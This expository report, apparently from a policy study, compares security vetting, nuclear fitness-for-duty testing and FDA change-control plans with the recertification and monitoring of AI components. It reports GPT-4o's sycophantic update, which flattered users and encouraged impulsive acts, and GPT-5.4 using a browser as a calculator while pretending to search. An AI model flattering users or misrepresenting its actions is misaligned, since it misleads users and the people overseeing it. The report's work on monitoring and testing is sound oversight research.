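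Many testers look for failures instead of sampling ordinary inputs. This helps developers fix faults, but the number of faults found is a poor guide to how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

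### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate rare failures in language models without running millions of trials. One difficulty is that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times.

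Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Testers choose cases that are likely to fail, then correct for how rare those cases are in service. Suppose sunlight glints off clouds in one image in 1,000, and engineers suspect that this glint causes a warning component to fail. They test the component on 50,000 images with glint and 50,000 without. If it fails on 50 of the glint images and none of the others, its failure rate on glint images is one in 1,000, and its estimated failure rate from glint in service is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

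This takes 100,000 trials instead of several million, but it could miss other weaknesses. If the component handles 50,000 ordinary images without a failure, the rule of three implies only that its failure rate on such images is probably below 60 in a million. A weakness that the engineers did not suspect could still cause far more failures than the glint does.

Angell and colleagues applied the method by altering each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the method on school-level math problems whose names and numbers varied. The failures were heavily clustered; in one problem about juggling balls, about 82 percent of a small OpenAI model's errors involved the fraction 2/7.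 A program that learned to concentrate on such cases needed up to 156 times fewer runs.

The estimates are only as realistic as the inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, in some cases from as few as 200 trials. The researchers generated the prompts from random numbers with the help of a second model, and the results changed when they used a different one. They present the estimates as a way to compare models, and say the figures do not show how often the behavior occurs in real use.

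In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues removed the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write its own. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in the new answers and compared those rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially.

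OpenAI's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most such errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. But even in a more realistic simulation, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

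Researchers have to extrapolate to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny. They plotted the risk of the ten riskiest prompts against their rarity, using a scale on which the points usually fall on a straight line, and extended the line to rarer prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

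The method assumes that the 900 prompts come from the same source as the 90,000, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against adversaries who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly even on ordinary users' prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

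In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of one million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts after deployment would contain about 100. If the model's behavior on common prompts is largely unrelated to its behavior on these rare ones, no forecast based on the common prompts can work.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves so that their worst failures would be easier to forecast. In artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and by a factor of 14 in a maze-like world with rare traps. It also made the worst failures less severe. The training repeatedly compares forecasts from a small set of examples with the results on a much larger one, so the larger set probably has to include the rare cases, which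 would be hard to arrange for a kind of attack that no one has seen.

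## Continuous vetting of clearance holders and recertification of changed models

A background investigation covers a person's life only up to the day it ends. For decades the US government dealt with this by repeating the investigation, usually every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for Secret. If a Top Secret holder got into trouble at a random point between investigations and nobody reported it, the next investigation would be two and a half years away on average. Test results for an AI component also go out of date, often faster, because developers can replace the model or the software around it overnight.

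### How continuous vetting works

In 2018 the Performance Accountability Council, a group led by the senior officials who oversee federal personnel vetting, began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its main change is continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records on people who have already passed an investigation. The key sources are criminal records, suspicious financial transactions, counterterrorism databases, international travel and credit reports, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*.

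The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and runs the main continuous vetting service. When its automated system raises an alert, staff first check whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide how those facts affect the clearance. Adjudicators may work with the person to resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to Biometric Update. The person's commander separately decides whether they can continue nuclear duty, but losing the clearance also ends PRP certification.

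The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an alert that DCSA received on July 31 of the program's first year, about an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault over an incident the day before. Staff validated the alert immediately and told the person's security manager and the police. Inside Defense reported that the agency had a validated alert for one clearance holder eight years before the next scheduled reinvestigation. Officials picked these cases to show the program working, so they don't show how fast it usually is.

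DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). GAO's *Federal Workforce* cites the Performance Accountability Council as saying that continuous vetting already covered everyone in a national security position. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The council expects continuous vetting to reach the whole federal workforce by September 2028, according to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

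### Backlogs and late software

Faster detection produces more work. Alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). Part of the increase comes from growth in enrollment. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that cases requiring an investigator to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

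Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. That is five times GAO's figure for a program spanning many agencies, so the department and GAO must count alerts differently. At the department's rate, about 5,500 alerts arrive each day and some 72,000 are under review at any time. The department rated 2 percent of its alerts high-risk, so if those took as long to review as the rest, about 1,400 of them would be under review at any time. Contractors have complained that unresolved alerts stop cleared employees from moving to new jobs.

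The computer system meant to handle all this is late. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but now aims for the end of fiscal 2027. It spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones through fiscal 2024. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The council itself rates the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor."

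The program's records are also unreliable. GAO examined data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete. In January 2026 a software release made some Defense Department personnel wrongly appear as no longer enrolled, according to DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026).

### What colleagues saw in the Teixeira case

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. He had a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

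The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's unit had seen warning signs. In September 2022 he took notes on classified intelligence, and in October he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing. His supervisors told him to stop looking for intelligence he did not need. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. A few members of the unit who knew more than the others deliberately did not report all of it, some because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that if they had reported everything, the leak would probably have ended several months earlier.

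By then the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting, which checks records such as credit reports and police databases. Those records don't show whether someone is reading intelligence files at work. Teixeira's colleagues saw him doing so, and logs of the files he opened could also have shown it.

Knowing about a concern is also not enough if nobody acts on it. In September 2026 an inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes that the employees held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

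An AI component also has outside records, such as test certificates and the vendor's reports on security flaws. Checking these regularly is useful, but the Teixeira case suggests reviewers also need to see what the component does in service.

### What counts as the same model

A rule that requires a fresh review of changed models must define what counts as a change. In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that this seemed impossible (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, so he could not see "anywhere where drift could happen."

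His argument holds only if everything around the file also stays the same. A certificate for an AI component should therefore cover:

- the weights, meaning the model's parameters;
- the settings that control how it produces an answer, such as how long it reasons;
- its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tools it can use;
- the sources of its data;
- the software and type of chip that run it;
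- the job it does and the conditions in which it does it.

The last item matters because a model that sorts maintenance records well may be useless for sorting warning data, even with identical weights.

Engineers can check most of the list with digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change whenever the file does. If a component's fingerprint no longer matches the certificate, it is no longer the certified component. This rule is strict and easy to enforce, but it treats a one-line security patch like a new model. A looser rule would count two versions as the same if they perform equally well on a set of tests. That permits harmless updates, but the versions might differ in ways the tests don't cover.

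The two rules work better together. A changed fingerprint can determine whether a review takes place, and the nature of the change determines how much testing the review needs.

### What to log and what should trigger a review

Reviewers would need a log that links each output to the exact configuration that produced it. The log should also record the input or a summary of it, any time an operator overruled the component, and the true answer once someone knows it. For a warning component, the true answer often comes within minutes, when an apparent launch turns out to be a fire or a reflection.

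| Trigger | How reviewers would notice | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Fingerprint | Full set of certification tests |
| New prompt, tool or setting | Fingerprint | Tests of the whole component, before release |
| New data source | Change request, checks on incoming data | Tests on data from the new source |
| New chip or supporting software | Fingerprint | Comparison with the old version on the same inputs |
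| Drift in inputs or outputs | Statistics from the log | Investigation, then tests if the cause is unclear |
| Incident or near miss | Operators' reports | Suspension if the cause could recur |
| Newly found weakness in similar models | Vendors' and researchers' reports | A test for that weakness |

Drift here means a gradual change across many inputs or outputs. Checks on single unfamiliar inputs are a separate safeguard. If a component normally flags 100 of every 10,000 images, the count would usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so a count of 150 would be worth investigating. The cause might be a fault, a dirty sensor or the wildfire season.

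Engineers who monitor many such statistics will get false alerts, as the people who review vetting alerts do. If the engineers track 100 statistics a day, each set to raise an alert on 1 percent of normal days, they will get about one false alert a day.

Federal guidance already covers some monitoring and retesting of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 AI risk framework recommends plans for monitoring AI after deployment, including user reports, incident response and change management. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office directed agencies to monitor their high-impact AI for problems such as drift, but it exempted national security systems. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after changes to their software. A warning component could fall outside both the memo, because it is part of a national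 security system, and the directive, because it is not a weapon.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

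OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The model then passed its checks before release. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

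The user trial was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model flattering. A model that has learned to win approval will probably also win it in a trial. This is a common-mode failure, since one cause weakened both the training and the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block a release over concerns about behavior, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good.

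That promise resembles the PRP's loss-of-confidence rule. Its usefulness depends on how often testers' doubts are justified, and OpenAI gives no figures on that. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, including the good ones, managers will soon learn to ignore their doubts.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. The cause was three bugs in the systems that run them, which McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes:

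- **Misrouting.** From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change in how the system spread its workload, on August 29, raised the share to 16 percent at the worst point two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble.
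- **Corrupted output.** On August 25 engineers misconfigured some servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code.
- **A compiler fault.** Claude writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, then choosing among the likeliest. On one type of chip, a shortcut for finding the likeliest words sometimes dropped the best one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

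The compiler fault was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of updates from the time, shows the diagnosis changing. On September 9 Anthropic announced that it had resolved two bugs, and three days later it found that the second also affected another model.

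Users' complaints led Anthropic to the bugs. Its own tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Ordinary tests can miss a fault like the misrouting. Suppose a model normally answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone moves the score by about 9 or 10 questions from one run to the next. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong server, the score falls by at most eight, which will look like chance. At the 16 percent peak, 160 questions go to the wrong server. If one in ten of their otherwise correct answers comes out wrong, the score falls by about 14, which is still easy to dismiss.

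Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, also noted that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic checks on one piece of code) for the compiler problem. Such a test could compare the shortcut with a slower, exact calculation. It would find the fault directly if it happened to run under the conditions that trigger it, while a test of whole answers has to detect a small drop in quality.

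A similar problem occurred in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. The third added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with that line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure.

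### Which faults a PRP-style rule would have caught

A rule for AI models based on the Personnel Reliability Program would require a new review after any relevant change, let one official refuse certification, and keep the model under observation afterwards.

| Fault | What changed | Would the change trigger a review? | Would the review have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Weights | Yes | Only if the official acted on the testers' unease |
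| Claude misrouting | Request routing, then workload balancing | Only if the certificate covers the supporting software | Probably not at first, with so few requests going astray |
| Claude compiler fault | Code that chooses words | Only if the certificate covers the supporting software | Possibly, with a direct check of that code |
| Claude Code length limit | One line of the system prompt | Only if the certificate covers the prompt | Probably, with the broader tests |

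A rule that covered only new weights would have triggered a review only in the first case, where OpenAI had already reviewed and approved the model. If the certificate had also covered everything around the model, the other changes would have gone to a reviewer too, but the reviewer might still have lacked a good enough test.

Both companies found their problems mainly by observing the models in service. OpenAI noticed within days and Anthropic took weeks, but both relied heavily on reports from users. A military warning component might have a few dozen operators instead of millions of users. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000, a million users who each ask one question a day will see it about 1,000 times daily. Thirty operators who each check ten outputs a day will, between them, see it about once every three days, and may take it for an ordinary mistake. Automated tests on the live system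 therefore matter more for a small military component than for ChatGPT.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new application after every retraining.

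In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
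3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new types of scanner. The company can release the new version only if it finds at least 92 percent of the tumors in a set of test images never used for training, and does no worse than before on the old scanners. If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia too, it has to apply to the FDA, because that is a new use.

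For a warning component, a plan might permit security patches, small adjustments to the alarm threshold, and retraining on new images from the same satellites. A new kind of sensor or a new task would need full certification.

The AI incidents reveal two weaknesses in the scheme. It relies on tests chosen in advance, so a plan for GPT-4o written in 2024 might have had no test for flattery. And a developer that can try again after each failure may eventually pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5 percent chance of passing and the developer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Officials could limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data for each one.

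### Frequent reviews and slow fixes

Every review also delays the repair of faults that engineers already know about. Let *h* be the harm a known fault does each day and *L* the number of days a full review of the fix would take. Let *q* be the chance that the fix introduces a new fault that the review would have caught, and *H* the total harm that fault would do before someone stopped it. If the component has to stay in service, releasing the fix at once does less expected harm when:

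*h* × *L* > *q* × *H*

Suppose a known fault causes two extra false alarms a day and a full review of the fix takes 30 days. Waiting for the review would result in 60 extra false alarms. If the fix has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault that would cause 1,000 false alarms, releasing it immediately would cause an average of 50, so the military should release it. If the review took only 15 days, waiting would result in 30 false alarms and would be the better choice. Faster testing can therefore justify a strict rule that requires a full review before release.

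The calculation is less helpful when the possible harm is a mistaken belief that an attack is under way, because nobody can estimate *H* reliably and even a small *q* may be too much. It is then safer to take the component out of service during the review, as a commander suspends an officer, provided the operators can do the work without it.

Restoring the last certified version is often easier. OpenAI did this within about a day, and Anthropic also reversed several of its changes. But this doesn't help if the older version has the same fault. For example, an adversary might learn of a pattern that hides a missile launch from both versions. A certification scheme needs an emergency route for such cases, in which an official can approve a fix after a short set of tests and the full review takes place while the fix is in use.

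## Fitness-for-duty checks and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A reactor operator with a clean record may still arrive at work drunk or exhausted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, therefore requires power plants to check whether workers are currently fit for duty, as well as vetting their past. Similarly, an AI component that matches its certificate exactly can still receive an image it cannot handle. The nearest machine counterpart to a fitness-for-duty check is out-of-distribution detection, which compares each new input with the model's training and test data.

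### What power plants check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 26—Fitness for Duty Programs* covers everyone who can enter a reactor's protected area without an escort, including operators, maintenance staff and armed guards. It requires drug and alcohol tests before a worker first gets access, at random, after suspicious behavior, after serious events that involve human error, and during follow-up of past substance abuse.

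Each year a plant must carry out at least half as many random tests as it has people in the program. It must test at unpredictable times, including nights and weekends. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and a worker who has just been tested goes straight back into the pool. If a plant runs the minimum number of tests and spreads its selections evenly over the year, about 60 percent of workers will go the whole year without a random test, so the tests work largely by deterrence.

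For alcohol, the threshold depends on how long the person has been at work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 26.103 Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol* (2008):

| Time at work | Blood alcohol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.04 percent or more | Positive |
| At least 1 hour | 0.03 percent or more | Positive |
| At least 2 hours | 0.02 percent or more | Positive |
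| At least 3 hours | 0.01 to just under 0.02 percent | Negative, but no duty until someone finds the worker fit |

The thresholds presumably fall because the body clears alcohol during a shift. At a typical rate of 0.015 percentage points an hour, a worker who measures 0.02 percent after two hours started at about 0.05.

Separate rules limit fatigue by restricting working hours. Operators, guards and others in key jobs may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days, according to *§ 26.205 Work hours* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Plants must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average working week to 54 hours or less, with exceptions for events such as outages.

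These limits restrict working hours but do not measure alertness. Abrams notes that accidents and errors in round-the-clock industries increase between 3 and 5 a.m., and that the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 began at 4 a.m., when the crew had only recently started the night shift. A crew in that position could comply with every limit on hours and still not be alert.

Observation catches some impairment that the tests and limits miss. Plants train workers to recognize signs of impairment, and workers must report concerns about one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 26.77 Management actions regarding possible impairment* generally requires the plant to take anyone who appears impaired off duty immediately. A professional then assesses the worker. According to the text of the rule on FindLaw, a significant concern about impairment is enough to find the worker unfit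 even without conclusive evidence of a violation, but in that case the plant may not impose sanctions.

The rule mostly concerns present fitness, but one of its stated aims is assurance that workers are "trustworthy and reliable as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse."

### Late results and false specimens

On July 17, 2025, a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee took a random drug test. Two days later he was on duty at the reactor. On July 28, the laboratory reported that his specimen contained cocaine metabolites, which are left after the body breaks the drug down, at well above the federal cutoff (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*). The test detected drug use that no supervisor had noticed, but the result came too late to keep him off that shift. Because metabolites outlast the drug's effects, a random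 test is better evidence of a person's habits than of their fitness on the day, and this one could not show whether he was impaired on either day.

About 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat the test, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026). Usually the worker submits a substitute specimen, such as synthetic urine. The agency has proposed letting plants test saliva in all cases, because a collector can watch the worker provide it.

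The same proposal, published in June 2026, would cut the random testing rate for most employees of the plants' owners from 50 percent to 25 percent. The rate would stay at 50 percent for contractors, licensed operators, guards and some supervisors. At the lower rate, about 78 percent of workers would go a year without a random test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points to about 35 years of data in which the plants' own employees tested positive much less often than contractors. Moltzen reports that New York's state government objected, saying the agency had not properly analyzed the effects. The data do suggest that these employees are a lower risk, but more frequent testing in those years may be part of the reason so few tested positive.

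Every quarter, plants must send the laboratories samples with known contents, disguised as workers' specimens. Each year these blind samples reveal errors, including drugs that a laboratory failed to detect. The operators of an AI warning system could do the same by slipping images known to be unfamiliar into the stream a detector checks, with a hidden label so that nobody acts on them.

### Three ways to score an unfamiliar image

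A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can withhold that one answer or take the whole component off duty. Unlike a drug test, the detector gives its result almost at once, so the system can act before anyone uses the answer.

Suppose a component sorts heat sources in satellite images into launches, wildfires and reflections of sunlight. For each image, the model computes a number for every class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax formula turns the logits *f* into probabilities that add up to 1:

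*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) ÷ [exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + exp(*f*₃)]

The simplest detector uses the **maximum softmax probability**, which is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class. A low value means the probability is spread across several classes.

The **energy score**, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the overall size of the logits:

energy score = ln[exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + exp(*f*₃)]

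Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number, so familiar inputs have low energy. The general formula also has a scaling factor called temperature, set to 1 here. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit falls by 4, the probabilities stay the same, but the energy score falls by 4.

**Distance in feature space** ignores the logits. Just before the model computes them, it represents the image as a list of numbers, called features. Engineers calculate the average features *μ* of each class in the training data, and a matrix *S* that describes how the features vary together. For an image with features *z*, the score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

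score = −min over classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*꜀) *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ

If the features vary independently, this means measuring how many standard deviations each feature is from the class average, squaring each number and adding the squares. Suppose there are two features, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and launches average (9, 2). An image at (9, 7) is zero standard deviations away on the first feature and five on the second, so the squares add to 25 and its score is −25.

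The table applies all three methods to invented images. In each case the model's answer is "launch", which is also the nearest class.

| Image | Logits: launch, wildfire, reflection | Features | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 6, 1, 0 | (9, 3) | 0.991 | 6.01 | −1 |
| Faint launch | 2, 1.5, 1 | (6, 2) | 0.506 | 2.68 | −2.25 |
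| Unfamiliar object | 2, −3, −4 | (9, 7) | 0.991 | 2.01 | −25 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the softmax detector rejects the faint launch and accepts the unfamiliar object. With a threshold of 4, the energy detector rejects both. With a threshold of −9, the feature detector rejects only the unfamiliar object, which is the right result. But the example favors the feature method, because the unfamiliar object happens to differ on a feature that the model records.

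### How researchers measure detectors

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If four familiar images score 9, 7, 6 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 3, there are eight pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The familiar image scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

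The other figure is the false-positive rate at 95 percent true positives, or FPR@95. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, and the FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. "Positive" here normally means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector failed to flag. In drug testing and most other screening, a false positive is a false alarm, so anyone who compares detectors should check which convention a paper uses.

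Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Detection methods based on logits (a model's raw class scores), including maximum softmax probability and the energy score, had an average FPR@95 of over 60 percent. This means that when the methods were set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, they also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

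Researchers call a shift near when the new inputs resemble the familiar ones, and far when they are very different. Near shifts tend to be harder, but some far ones defeat detectors too:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes, cats and trucks | Dogs | Near | Feature distance | AUROC 0.537 |
| ImageNet photos that fit several categories | ImageNet-OOD, photos from other categories | Near | Logits | AUROC about 0.6 |
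| ImageNet photos | Striped textures | Far | Logits | About the same as guessing |

The feature detector doesn't flag dogs as unfamiliar because a model that only has to tell cats from airplanes and trucks can do so without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features of the two animals largely overlap.

### What a detector can learn

A detector of unfamiliar inputs normally learns only from familiar ones. An image of a strange heat source might show a rare example of something ordinary, or it might show something new. If the training data would look the same in either case, the detector has to give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

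Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn to separate them as well as possible for every kind of unfamiliar input. Learning is possible under stricter conditions, for example when the two never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even at 100 by 100 pixels there are more than anyone could sample. A detector may still work well on particular kinds of unfamiliar input, and engineers have to find out which by testing.

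Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that these detectors don't measure whether an image came from a different source. Softmax and energy detectors measure how unsure the model is about which known class to choose, and feature detectors measure whether the image has unusual features. A detector may therefore flag a faint launch, which is familiar but ambiguous, and miss an unfamiliar object that the model confuses with a clear launch.

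They also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Training on examples of unfamiliar images.** This helped with most new categories but reduced accuracy by more than ten percent on altered versions of familiar images.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** Researchers trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters.
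- **Using a bigger model.** As a best case, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images together, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95.

A defender of these detectors could reply that operators need to know when the component is likely to be wrong, not where an image came from. Rejecting a faint launch would then be useful, because a person should look at it, and accepting an unfamiliar image would be harmless if the component labels it correctly. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes, such as noisy images, it is often better for a model to cope than to flag them. The reply does not cover images that belong to none of the component's classes, because any label it gives them is wrong. For a missile-warning component, these might include a burning gas pipeline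 or a new type of rocket.

### An alarm budget

Benchmarks conventionally set a detector to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs, but a warning center could not run a component with that setting. If the detector checks once a minute, it makes 1,440 checks a day. Rejecting 5 percent of normal inputs would take the component out of service 72 times a day without cause. If each removal lasted ten minutes and checks resumed afterwards, the component would be out of service about a third of the time.

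Suppose commanders will tolerate one false removal a month. A 30-day month has 43,200 checks, so the false rejection rate must be about 1 in 43,200, or 2.3 in 100,000. Engineers have to lower the threshold to reach that rate, and the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

How much more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of the same width, with averages three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.98, far better than the results above.

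| False removals allowed | False rejection rate per check | Unfamiliar inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 72 a day | 5% | 91% |
| 1 a day | 0.07% | 42% |
| 1 a month | 0.0023% | 14% |

A detector that looks excellent on a benchmark would therefore miss six out of seven unfamiliar inputs at a tolerable rate of false removals. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so many removals may be false even at this setting, for the same base-rate reason that spies are hard to screen for. Engineers would have trouble confirming the false-removal rate, because the rule of three would require about 130,000 independent normal inputs with no rejections, or three months of checks.

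One way to improve the trade-off is to keep the 5 percent threshold but remove the component only after four rejections in a row. If the checks were independent, this would cause a false removal about once every four months, and a novelty lasting four minutes would still have a 69 percent chance of triggering a removal. But consecutive images of the same clouds are far from independent, so false removals would be more common. The delay also matters, because a missile from another continent takes only about half an hour to arrive.

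Another option is to have an analyst review each rejection, and to reserve removal for cases the analyst cannot resolve. At two minutes each, reviewing 72 false rejections a day would take about two and a half hours. That is manageable, provided the analyst keeps looking carefully after weeks in which nearly every rejection was false.

### The false alarms of 1983 and 1980

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm it. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the system had not been designed for.

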